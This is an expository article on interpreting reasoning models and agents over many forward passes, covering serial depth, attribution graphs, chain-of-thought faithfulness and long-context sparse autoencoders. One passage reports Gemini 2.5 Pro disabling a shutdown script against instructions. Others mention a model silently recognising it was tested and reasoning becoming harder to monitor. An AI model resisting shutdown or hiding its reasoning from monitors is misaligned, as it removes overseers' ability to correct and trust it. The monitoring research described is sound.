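# Interpreting computation spread across many autoregressive steps and agent loops

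## What a language model carries from one step to the next

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program runs the network, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Almost all such models use the transformer architecture, which dates from 2017. In recent years developers have trained *reasoning models*, which generate long reasoning (a reasoning trace, or chain of thought) before they answer. Developers have also built *agents* by letting a model call tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeding the results back to it.

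Most interpretability methods explain a single run of a language model by tracing how its internal activity led to the one token it produced. A reasoning model arrives at its answer after thousands of runs, and an agent may need far more, with each run starting from text that earlier runs produced. How much an explanation of one run leaves out depends on what passes between runs.

### One autoregressive step

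A *forward pass* is one run of the network, from its input tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the arithmetic. The network first adds a vector for each token, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, to a vector for the token's position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*.

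A layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At every position i, the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The product qᵢ·kⱼ, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, measures how well the key at position j matches the query at position i. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. In a model that generates text, a mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it. The second part, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

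After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The computation is deterministic up to this point, but the program then samples one token at random from the distribution. It appends that token to the input, which completes an *autoregressive step*, and the next forward pass runs on text that is one token longer.

Because of the mask, adding a token at the end doesn't change the vectors at earlier positions. Software therefore stores the keys and values of those positions in a *key-value cache* and computes only the newest position. This saves a lot of computation, but *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cache holds nothing the model could not recompute from the tokens. Given the weights and sampling settings, the text so far determines the distribution of everything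 that follows, and with the random seed it determines the exact continuation. This holds only while the cache matches the text. If a program deleted an early passage but kept the cached entries of later positions, those entries would still contain information from the deleted words.

Sampling severely compresses a model's final vector into a single token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses as one test case a transformer with 2,048 numbers in its residual stream and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the final vector occupies 32,768 bits, while the choice of one token conveys at most about 17. This is the *token bottleneck*. Later positions can still use the rest of the work at that position because its keys and values remain in the cache. However, the layers that can use them are restricted,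 and the argument about serial depth below depends on this restriction.

### The agent loop

An agent runs many autoregressive steps inside a larger loop. Each cycle starts with an observation oₜ, such as a program's output. A *context-update rule* U combines it with the earlier context and the last action to give the new context cₜ = U(cₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). The model then generates an action aₜ from cₜ, often after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The environment carries out the action and returns oₜ₊₁. In the simplest agents, U only appends to the context. Long-running agents also use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older text, or keep notes in files and read them back later.

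Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treat the model together with its compaction and memories as one AI system, excluding the computer and the people it interacts with through its tools. That boundary suits their purpose of measuring hidden computation, but it leaves out part of what persists. The text determines the distribution of what comes next for a model working alone, but for an agent one also needs the state of the environment, including the files it has edited, the processes it has started, and whatever other people have changed in the meantime. Compaction also makes an agent's earlier actions harder to explain. Once compaction has dropped the text behind an action, recomputing the model's internal state at that moment requires a saved log because the current context is no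 longer enough.

### Reasoning tokens as state

Levy and colleagues argue against reading a reasoning model's text as the explanation of what the model did, even if that text is what carries the model from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets to what it was on entering, and in each interval the person may add one word to the board. The person would write down intermediate results, abbreviations and private marks, and do much of the thinking without recording it. An observer who read the board as prose could easily misunderstand it. In a shorter account of the same idea, Levy and colleagues bring the analogy closer to a transformer by having the person reread the board from the start before each interval and so reconstruct the mental work behind every word. The board still determines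 everything the person reconstructs, but that includes thinking the words don't record.

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning tokens are state, information that lets a process continue, whether or not their English meaning describes the computation. The text may leave out part of the computation. Suppose a function computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones, and writes one number per call: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is needed to compute the next, but the list does not show the multiplications and additions that produced 42. Another function could compute two numbers per call and write only the second. The text may also mean something other than what it appears to mean. A function that adds 10 to everything it writes and subtracts 10 from everything it reads would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report 42 at the end.

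The examples show that this can happen, but how often it happens in trained models is an empirical question. Levy and colleagues go somewhat further than their evidence when they state flatly that a trace is not a faithful explanation. They cite studies in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, and others in which models trained to produce irrelevant traces still answered correctly. These findings support the weaker claim that a trace is not *reliably* a faithful explanation. Levy and colleagues also allow that training on vast amounts of human text may push models to use words in their ordinary senses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on the same tendency when they treat chain-of-thought tokens as readable, though they also grant that a readable token is a snapshot of part of the state and not an account of the algorithm. A trace can therefore show clearly what the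 model concluded at some point without showing how its layers reached that conclusion.

### Serial depth

The cache holds much more information than the text, but a model still needs the text to carry results from late layers back to early ones. The vector at position i after layer l depends on vectors from layer l−1, at position i and earlier positions. A result that layer 30 computes at one position is therefore available at later positions only from layer 31 upward. It can reach the early layers only if the model turns it into a token, which enters the next forward pass at the first layer. If each operation in a chain needs the result of the one before, and each takes a layer, a chain longer than the number of layers has to pass through generated text.

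*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers, on ten hard mathematics problems. The model's responses averaged 4,208 tokens. Without feedback through tokens, no chain of computation in this model can run through more than 48 layers in sequence, however long the preceding text. With feedback, the longest possible chain in a response of average length is 48 × 4,208, or about 202,000 layers. This is only an upper bound on what the model used. Many tokens in a trace are filler or follow predictably from earlier ones, and resampling experiments suggest that a minority of sentences largely determine the direction of the reasoning.

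Counting layers is also crude. Adding up a thousand numbers looks like a long sequence of operations, but a machine that adds them in pairs, then adds the pairs, finishes in ten rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore borrow a measure from complexity theory, circuit depth: the length of the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, where each gate takes at most two inputs. *Opaque serial depth* is the longest such path that avoids every point a human could read, such as a generated token. For Google's Gemma 3 models they calculated upper bounds between 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest, at maximum context length. Doubling the context of the largest adds only 20. Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation for standard transformers,

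depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text. Depth grows in proportion to the layers and only slowly with anything else. On their definition a whole agent run has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass at full context length, even with compaction and stored notes, so long as everything that passes between the steps is text of the kind the model learned to produce in training. They designed the measure to ignore whether that text stays intelligible. A model whose reasoning had decayed into gibberish would score no worse, which makes low opaque depth a fact about architecture and no guarantee that anyone can follow the trace.

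Other designs loosen the constraint. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the final vector back into the first layer in place of a token, so a thousand steps of reasoning multiply the opaque depth by a thousand. Recurrent layers such as those in the Chinese model Kimi K3 add much less opaque depth, since a fairly shallow circuit can compute the same result in parallel. For some designs, the opaque depth depends on whether the material passed between steps counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma refines many tokens at once over repeated passes and hands both vectors and tokens from each pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at up to 608,016 if the material between passes counts as opaque and at 23,571 if it counts as readable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model.

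Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the leading commercial models because their architectures are secret. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped model, one that applies the same layers repeatedly before emitting a token. OpenAI's chief scientist has stated that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is correct, the argument from serial depth still applies to Astra, with a somewhat higher limit on how much serial computation it can do between tokens.

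### What theorems establish about longer reasoning

Complexity theorists have proved versions of this argument for idealized transformers. They fix the number of layers, let the input grow without limit, and work out which problems the network can solve with a given number of generated tokens.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assume that the network rounds every number to a constant number of bits. Without a chain of thought, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class covering circuits of fixed depth built from AND, OR and NOT gates. With T generated tokens, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can, provided the width of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. This gain is proven, because even deciding whether most bits in a string are 1 is outside AC⁰. Li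 and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks such as composing permutations and repeated squaring. A few layers were enough with a chain of thought, while networks without one needed many layers or failed.

Constant precision is a restrictive assumption because it prevents attention from averaging evenly over a long input. Most of the literature lets precision grow with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer that answers immediately is then confined to TC⁰, which adds gates that take a majority vote. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a logarithmic number of reasoning steps adds little to this, while a number proportional to the input length lets the model simulate any finite-state machine. A polynomial number lets it solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial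 time. These constructions need slightly nonstandard normalization and masking, and heads that divide their attention equally among the best-matching positions.

Almost everyone in the field believes that P is larger than TC⁰, but no one has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed the question as open in August 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, on November 23, but that result does not separate TC⁰ from P.

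A newer theorem compares long chains of thought with longer ones and does not rely on the conjecture. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that raising the number of steps from r(n) to r(n)¹⁺ᵋ, for any ε above zero, always makes more problems solvable. The known simulations between transformers and Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) give a much coarser result, separating only t steps from t⁹. Le and colleagues narrowed this gap by padding inputs with dummy symbols, since a longer input permits more steps. Their theorem requires at least as many steps as input tokens and relies on idealizations close to Merrill and Sabharwal's.

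All of these results concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training finds such weights, or that a real model uses its tokens in this way. But the proofs do show how tokens can be used. In the standard construction, the transformer imitates a Turing machine and generates tokens that record what the machine does at each step. To find the symbol under the machine's reading head, the transformer uses attention to add up the recorded head movements, locate the last step at which the head was in the same place, and retrieve what the machine wrote there. These tokens, which record the machine's steps but do not describe the lookup, are state in exactly Levy and colleagues' sense.

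### Methods built for a single pass

Established interpretability tools analyze a single forward pass. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction in the residual stream, that corresponds to some property of the text, such as its language. Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separately trained model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations. It shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can apply *activation patching*, in which they copy an activation from one run into another and check whether the output changes. A *circuit* is a set of components, such as a few attention heads and the features they connect, that together carry out an identifiable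 part of the computation.

These tools can be applied to any single token, however long the trace. Since the preceding text fixes the distribution over the next token, a researcher can run the network over the first 4,207 tokens of a trace, recover every internal vector, and study how token 4,208 came about. But that explanation takes the 4,207 earlier tokens as given, and the reason for the answer may lie in how one of them came to be there. Bogdan and colleagues consider the single-pass framework too fine-grained for models that read their own output. *Thought Branches*, a later talk by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), lists what makes reasoning models hard to interpret. One difficulty is serial depth. Another is that sampling is random, so one trace is a single draw from many possible ones. Tokens are also discrete, so derivatives, on which many attribution methods depend, do not pass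 through them. Finally, it is unclear whether the natural unit of analysis is a token, a sentence or something larger.

How far can methods designed for one forward pass explain behavior that takes thousands of them, and what do researchers have to add to follow a cause from one step to the next? An older approach comes from dynamical-systems theory, which studies update rules applied repeatedly, as happens when a model extends its own text. Researchers have used its methods to explain how small recurrent neural networks work, by finding the states they settle into and the paths between those states. Those networks carried a fixed-size vector from step to step, whereas a transformer carries a growing text and makes a random, discrete choice at every token. Do the same methods still work on reasoning models and agents?

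## Explaining long reasoning one forward pass at a time

A simple argument suggests that single-pass methods could explain everything a reasoning model writes. The probability that a model answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁ to yₙ is a product,

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

and one forward pass computes each factor. Suppose researchers could explain completely how every pass turned the text before it into a distribution. Each explanation would take the earlier tokens as given, but those would have explanations of their own, all the way back to the prompt. With a record of the random draws, these explanations would account for the whole trace. For an agent, one would add a log of what the tools returned and of any text the context-update rule removed. Nothing could slip past such an account, since an early token can affect a later one only through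 forward passes that read it.

The argument is correct, but a complete account can still be useless. A log of every instruction a processor executes fully accounts for a program's run, but no programmer would read it through to find out why the program printed the wrong total. If the explanation of each token had only a hundred parts, the account of a 4,208-token trace would have more than 400,000, with nothing to mark the few that decided the answer.

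The account also covers only the trace that happened. Suppose a model wrote "Wait" where it could easily have written "So". The forward pass gives the probability of both words but does not show where "So" would have led. The probability of an answer after "So" is the sum of the probabilities of every continuation that ends in that answer. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are Vᵏ continuations of length k, so in practice researchers estimate the sum by sampling. If nearly all continuations from "So" reach the same answer as the original trace, the choice of "Wait" made little difference, however well one understands why the model made it. Understanding the mechanism, rather than just one run, would help with other texts too, but one would still have to apply that understanding token by token along many continuations, which amounts to running the model.

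So the completeness argument doesn't settle much. It remains to be seen how much researchers have learned about multi-step reasoning from single passes.

### Attribution graphs for a single step

The most detailed explanations of a forward pass take the form of an *attribution graph*, a directed graph whose weighted edges show how much one element contributed to a later one. The feed-forward layers make such graphs hard to draw, because thousands of their internal numbers are active at once and few mean anything alone. Researchers therefore train a *transcoder* for each layer. It turns the layer's input x into a much longer list of features f, sets all but the k largest to zero, and computes from the rest an approximation of the layer's output:

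f = TopK(W₁x + b₁),  W₂f + b₂ ≈ MLP(x),

where MLP stands for the feed-forward layer. A sparse autoencoder only rewrites an activation, while a transcoder does the layer's work and can take its place in the network.

In the resulting *replacement model*, the nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate next tokens. An edge from feature s to a later node t has the weight aₛ·wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the effect of one unit of s on t. A program works backward from the output and keeps the strongest paths. The arithmetic is this simple because the method fixes the attention weights at the values they had on that text. The graph can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. This is a serious gap in long traces, where much depends on which earlier passage the model attends to.

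The graph also stops at the input tokens, including those the model generated. A graph for the step "14 + 7 = 21" may show that the model used the token 14. Explaining how the model arrived at 14 requires another graph, or one of the newer methods that trace back through generated tokens.

### Predicting errors from the graph

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), to test whether the graphs of wrong steps differ from those of right ones. They studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which writes an ordinary chain of thought, and avoided reasoning models because search and backtracking would obscure what happens within a single step. As a result, they did not test CRV on the long traces that make interpretation hard.

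The researchers had the model solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They could not use existing collections of labeled reasoning, which contain only text, because CRV needs the activations of the model that produced the text. A parser checked each step of the synthetic Boolean and arithmetic tasks. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model judged the steps, and the researchers reviewed a substantial part of its judgments by hand.

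CRV builds one graph per step, prunes it to the nodes and edges that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and reduces it to a fixed list of numbers. Some of these describe the whole graph, such as the count of active features and the entropy of the output. Others describe how strongly the features at its nodes fire, how much they influence the output, and which layers they are in. The rest describe the connections between nodes, such as how dense the graph is and whether it has hubs. A classifier made of many small decision trees then uses these numbers to predict whether the step is wrong.

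The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 50%. For each test task, the table compares the best of ten baselines with classifiers trained on different data.

| Test task | Best baseline | Trained on Boolean | Trained on arithmetic | Trained on GSM8K | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
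| Boolean | 58.8 | 75.9 | 61.6 | 45.8 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 69.6 | 92.5 | 55.1 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

On its own task, CRV beat every baseline, including probes on the step's average hidden state, which scored barely above chance. Its lead on arithmetic held for expressions with five, seven and ten operators, so it was not just detecting longer problems. It is weaker as a practical detector than the table suggests, because it had to flag 37% of the correct arithmetic steps and 80% of the correct GSM8K steps to catch 95% of the errors. Zhao and colleagues consider it too computationally intensive for everyday use and present it as a scientific instrument.

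The classifiers transferred poorly between tasks. In five of six cases, a classifier trained on one task did worse on another than the best baseline, and twice it did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that each classifier learned what the difficult steps of its own task look like. Under either explanation, a verifier of this kind trained on arithmetic can't be trusted to check an agent's plans.

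The wiring of the graph mattered least. On arithmetic, removing the numbers that describe it lowered AUROC by 1.6 points, compared with 4.2 for the statistics on individual features. When Zhao and colleagues projected the GSM8K graphs onto two dimensions, some correct steps occupied a region of their own, but the incorrect steps lay among other correct ones, meaning that many errors look much like valid steps inside the model.

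The interventions come closer to an explanation. Asked to evaluate (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and finished with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed an unusually active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplying. They reran the model up to that point and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In a second case, they corrected an error by amplifying a feature that was too weak.

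These are two selected examples, and Zhao and colleagues do not offer the technique as a general repair. Suppressing a multiplication feature just before the output predictably stops the model from multiplying, but it does not explain why the feature became active one step too early, which is the harder question. The interventions were also made in the replacement model, whose transcoders only approximate the original layers. Still, the example shows how a local change can spread. Once the model had written 21, every later step took 21 as input, and the rest of the solution was correct.

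### Comparing the graph with the written reasoning

A reasoning step can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to detect this misrepresentation. Its method, CIE-Scorer, builds one representation of a reasoning trace from its graphs and another from its sentences, and treats a large distance between them as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

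Tracing every token in a long chain of reasoning would take too much memory, so the method selects a few tokens per sentence. It discards tokens the model was nearly certain of, then substitutes another token for each remaining candidate, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how far the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions shift. It traces a graph for the tokens that cause the largest shifts, and a small neural network compresses each graph into a vector. The "external" counterpart to these vectors is the sentence's average hidden state at layer 15. The method builds a graph from each set of vectors, with sentences as nodes and links between consecutive or similar sentences. The final score is the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance between the two graphs, which finds the best matching between them and adds up the remaining differences in their nodes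 and links.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and four sets of questions on logic, facts, algebra and biology, with human labels for unfaithful traces. CIE-Scorer's accuracy ranged from 69% to 78%, which was 3.3 to 11.5 points higher than the strongest competitor on each set. Its lead was smaller on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, at 1.4 to 4.2 points. CRV, which the researchers adapted to the same task, ran out of memory on two of the four sets on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes. CIE-Scorer needed about half as much memory at its peak.

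The score's meaning is less clear than its name suggests. Both pictures come from the model's activations, and training adjusts them until their distance matches the human labels. Nobody can observe the model's true reasoning directly, so annotators assign those labels from visible signs, such as a justification that seems made up after the fact. High accuracy therefore means agreement with careful readers. When Shen and colleagues chose tokens by uncertainty alone, without substituting any and regenerating the sentence, average accuracy fell from 75.5% to 65.5%. Even this circuit-based method works best when it tests what the model would have written after a different token, which a single forward pass cannot show.

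### Locating the moment when an answer forms

Simpler tools can address the narrower question of whether a model has computed its answer before it starts writing out its reasoning. If it has, the written reasoning might play no part in producing the answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with three worked examples that spelled out each intermediate value. They trained a separate linear probe for every token position, layer and variable, each on 10,000 problems, to predict the variable's value from the hidden state.

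Before Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe could read A with at most 18% accuracy and B, which takes one addition, with 50%. Once the model was writing the chain, accuracy for both rose above 97%, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other models behaved similarly. When a problem included a variable that the answer did not need, the best probe for it reached at most 44% accuracy, which suggests that the model mostly did not compute it.

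Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to check what the model relied on. They copied in activations from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, and counted how often the output switched to the other problem's answer. Patching the original problem statement had little effect on the final answer, while patching the chain of thought often changed it. The patches that changed the output were mainly to the equation the model was writing or the most recent one that stated a value it needed.

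Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought is faithful in these tasks. Their evidence supports the view of reasoning tokens as state, since the model writes each result into the text and reads it back from there. The evidence is of little use for judging whether models omit steps, because the examples in the prompt gave the model no reason to skip any. Results can differ on easier questions. Kudo and colleagues mention work by Kyle Cox in which a probe predicted answers before any reasoning on tasks such as sports questions, which a model can answer from memory.

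Arithmetic on a fixed template also suits these methods unusually well. Token 17 plays the same role in every problem, so a probe trained there is easy to interpret, and activations from one run can be patched into another at the same position. Two real reasoning traces for the same question may not line up this way after the first sentence.

Localization can fail even on controlled tasks. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about invented entities. Some models learned to give only the answer, while others learned to write the intermediate facts first. The researchers then applied *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that damages the input and restores one internal state at a time to see which one brings the answer back.

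Two of the tasks were picking the entity with the highest or lowest value and sorting entities by value. In models that answered directly, the states that most affected the answer were mainly in layers 1 to 7. In models that wrote a chain of thought, the tracing showed no clear pattern for either task. Consistent with this, probes could read the answer at almost any layer after a chain, but without one it became readable only gradually from layer to layer. One plausible explanation is that, with all the values already in the text, the model can recover the answer by several routes, so restoring any single state makes little difference. The picking task offers the fairer comparison because both kinds of model solved most of its test problems (91% and 96% for three entities), whereas the direct-answer model solved only 18% of the sorting problems.

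A third task, following a chain of relations from a person to an employer to a city, gave the opposite result. Models without a chain of thought failed entirely on new entities. Models with one solved the task, and causal tracing showed a clear sequence of important states in their middle and upper layers. Pengmei and colleagues infer that a chain of thought lets a model adopt whatever structure a task requires. Their sequential task resembles Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic, where each step needs one or two recent results. Patching seems to work well on such tasks and poorly when an answer draws on many parts of the text at once, though a handful of toy tasks is weak evidence for a general rule.

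### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. One reason it gave was that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with the behavior that now matters, which involves large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. This is the judgment of experienced practitioners, and the team did not measure it.

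Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the full version of the announcement, that their team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations, without knowing what accuracy would be good enough. When it turned to concrete tasks, the team hoped that probes built on sparse features would generalize better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team now recommends first trying the methods that take the least effort, including prompting and reading the chain of thought.

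In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working as an agent, solving mathematics problems in a command-line environment, and had been told that it would be shut down when it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Reaching the same conclusion from a graph of any single token would have taken much longer. Nanda and colleagues still advise researchers who already have transcoders for a model to use such graphs routinely.

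This approach succeeded because the model wrote down the relevant reasoning, which newer models may do less. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team, too, has shifted from complete reverse-engineering toward safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's example favored reading the text, but Lindsey regards the decline in monitorability as a reason to improve tools that inspect activations directly.

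Such tools have already revealed things that a reader of the trace would have missed. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues detected signs that the model recognized it was being tested without writing that it did (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved method for reading the intermediate results of reasoning from a model's middle layers.

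The fact that a model can solve a problem silently does not show how often it leaves out reasoning when it is free to write. But the more work models do between tokens, the more researchers need single-pass methods, because the text leaves those steps out. The limit on serial depth makes this easier by confining that work to the layers these methods cover. For long runs, researchers would have to apply the methods at many thousands of positions, and could compare the readings only if a feature or probe meant the same thing late in the context as it did at the start.

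## Features and probes whose meaning shifts over a long context

Researchers usually find features and train probes on short text. They may train a sparse autoencoder on passages of a few hundred or a thousand tokens, and a truth probe on only single sentences. An agent may run for 50,000 tokens or more. By that point, attention has brought information from a lot of earlier text into the vector at each position, and the same direction may respond to something different from what it responded to in short text.

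### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about position

In symbols, a sparse autoencoder approximates the activation xₜ at position t by Dzₜ, where the columns of D are the feature directions and the code zₜ holds their strengths. Training minimizes

(1/T) Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ) ],

where R is a penalty that keeps most of the code at zero and λ sets its weight. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read this formula in Bayesian terms. The squared error corresponds to the likelihood of the data, and the penalty to a prior, an assumption about the codes made before seeing any data. Because the penalties for different positions add up, the corresponding probabilities multiply:

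P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T)).

The prior is a product of identical factors, one for each position, so the objective treats the codes as independent draws from one distribution. This implies that the features active at token 100 give no information about those at token 101, and that the expected number of active features is the same at token 50,000 as at token 5. TopK autoencoders are stricter and fix the number of active features at exactly k for every position. The data can outweigh the prior, so the learned features may still be correlated over time, but the objective does not encourage such correlations.

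Lubana and colleagues checked both assumptions on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To estimate how many directions the activations occupy at a given position, they took the vectors at that position from many texts and computed one divided by the average squared cosine similarity between pairs. For vectors spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the result is k. This estimate rose steadily with position, but stayed almost flat when they shuffled the positions within each text. They also found that the preceding 500 activations explained up to 80% of an activation's variance. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, 500 random directions would explain only about 22%.

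Lubana and colleagues proved that if activations vary in at least as many directions as the number of features the autoencoder allows, the autoencoder must assign different sets of features to some nearly identical activations. A researcher following one feature through a long text could therefore see it switch off even though the model's state had hardly changed.

The measured loss of reconstruction accuracy at later positions is modest so far. The autoencoders in *Llama Scope* (2024) were trained on 1,024-token sequences. Near token 8,192, their reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. *Gemma Scope* (2024) also found that error in the residual stream rises with position and then levels off. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) suggests that later positions are harder to reconstruct because they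 hold more features. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a feature keeps its meaning, since an autoencoder can reconstruct a vector well from features whose labels no longer fit.

### Separating what follows from the context

Lubana and colleagues propose *Temporal Feature Analysis*, which drops the independence assumption for the part of an activation that the context explains. The method works in four steps:

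1. It turns the current activation and all earlier ones into codes, using the dictionary D.
2. An attention layer compares the current code with the earlier ones and takes a weighted average of the earlier codes. This average is the *predictable* code, pₜ.
3. It subtracts Dpₜ from xₜ and encodes the remainder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This gives the *novel* code, nₜ.
4. Training minimizes the error of the sum, ‖xₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖², with the sparsity penalty on nₜ alone.

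The method scales the first part, which leaves a remainder roughly perpendicular to it. "Predictable" is slightly too strong a word, because the method uses the current activation to help choose which earlier codes to average, so it does not forecast the activation from the past alone.

Trained on a billion tokens, the method reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well as the best standard autoencoders, and the predictable part supplied 74–80% of the reconstruction's length. In 50 short synthetic stories, predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while standard codes mostly grouped tokens by their wording. The predictable code also reflected the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. In chats, it separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and changed smoothly from one token to the next.

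Smoothness on its own is weak evidence, because an average of many earlier codes is bound to change slowly. A more convincing test used an artificial map. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a 500-token random walk between neighboring words. The predictable codes reproduced the grid's layout, even though the grid existed only in the context, while standard codes reproduced it only partly. When the researchers replaced the final predictable code with that of another word, the model's next prediction changed as the grid required for four of the nine words, and no other kind of code allowed such an edit.

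However, the predictable code is dense, so one cannot read it as a short list of features. The two parts also compete to explain the same signal during training. On Llama, the novel part often dominated until the researchers changed its sparsity rule, and it dominated again in a deeper layer. None of the demonstrations used more than about 500 tokens.

### A timescale for every feature

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, take a simpler approach in which training sets how long each feature persists. They first tested whether ordinary features already carry over from token to token. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence coherent but destroys the larger context. They measured how far the activation stayed raised along a feature's direction after the feature fired. The signal faded roughly as a power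 of the distance, with an exponent of 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in the shuffled ones. By those fits, the signal at a distance of 100 tokens is 23% of its value at one token in natural text and under 2% in shuffled text. Earlier feature activations also helped reconstruct later vectors, but they removed less than 1% of the remaining error, and activations from shuffled text removed none.

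A Persistent SAE builds this into the model. At each token it computes a sparse activation aⱼ(t) for feature j and mixes it into a running state:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ · hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) · aⱼ(t).

The decoder reconstructs the activation from h. A feature with λⱼ near 0 depends mostly on the current token, while one with λⱼ near 1 averages over many tokens. Training sets λⱼ separately for each feature, up to a cap of 0.999. These values add about 16,000 parameters to a dictionary of 16,384 features, compared with about a billion for the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis.

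Reconstruction was about as good as with standard autoencoders. Most features were fast. The slowest 1% carried information about the topic. In text spliced together from exam questions on different subjects, they indicated the current subject almost as well as features chosen using subject labels. These slow features were also harder to describe in words than the fast ones.

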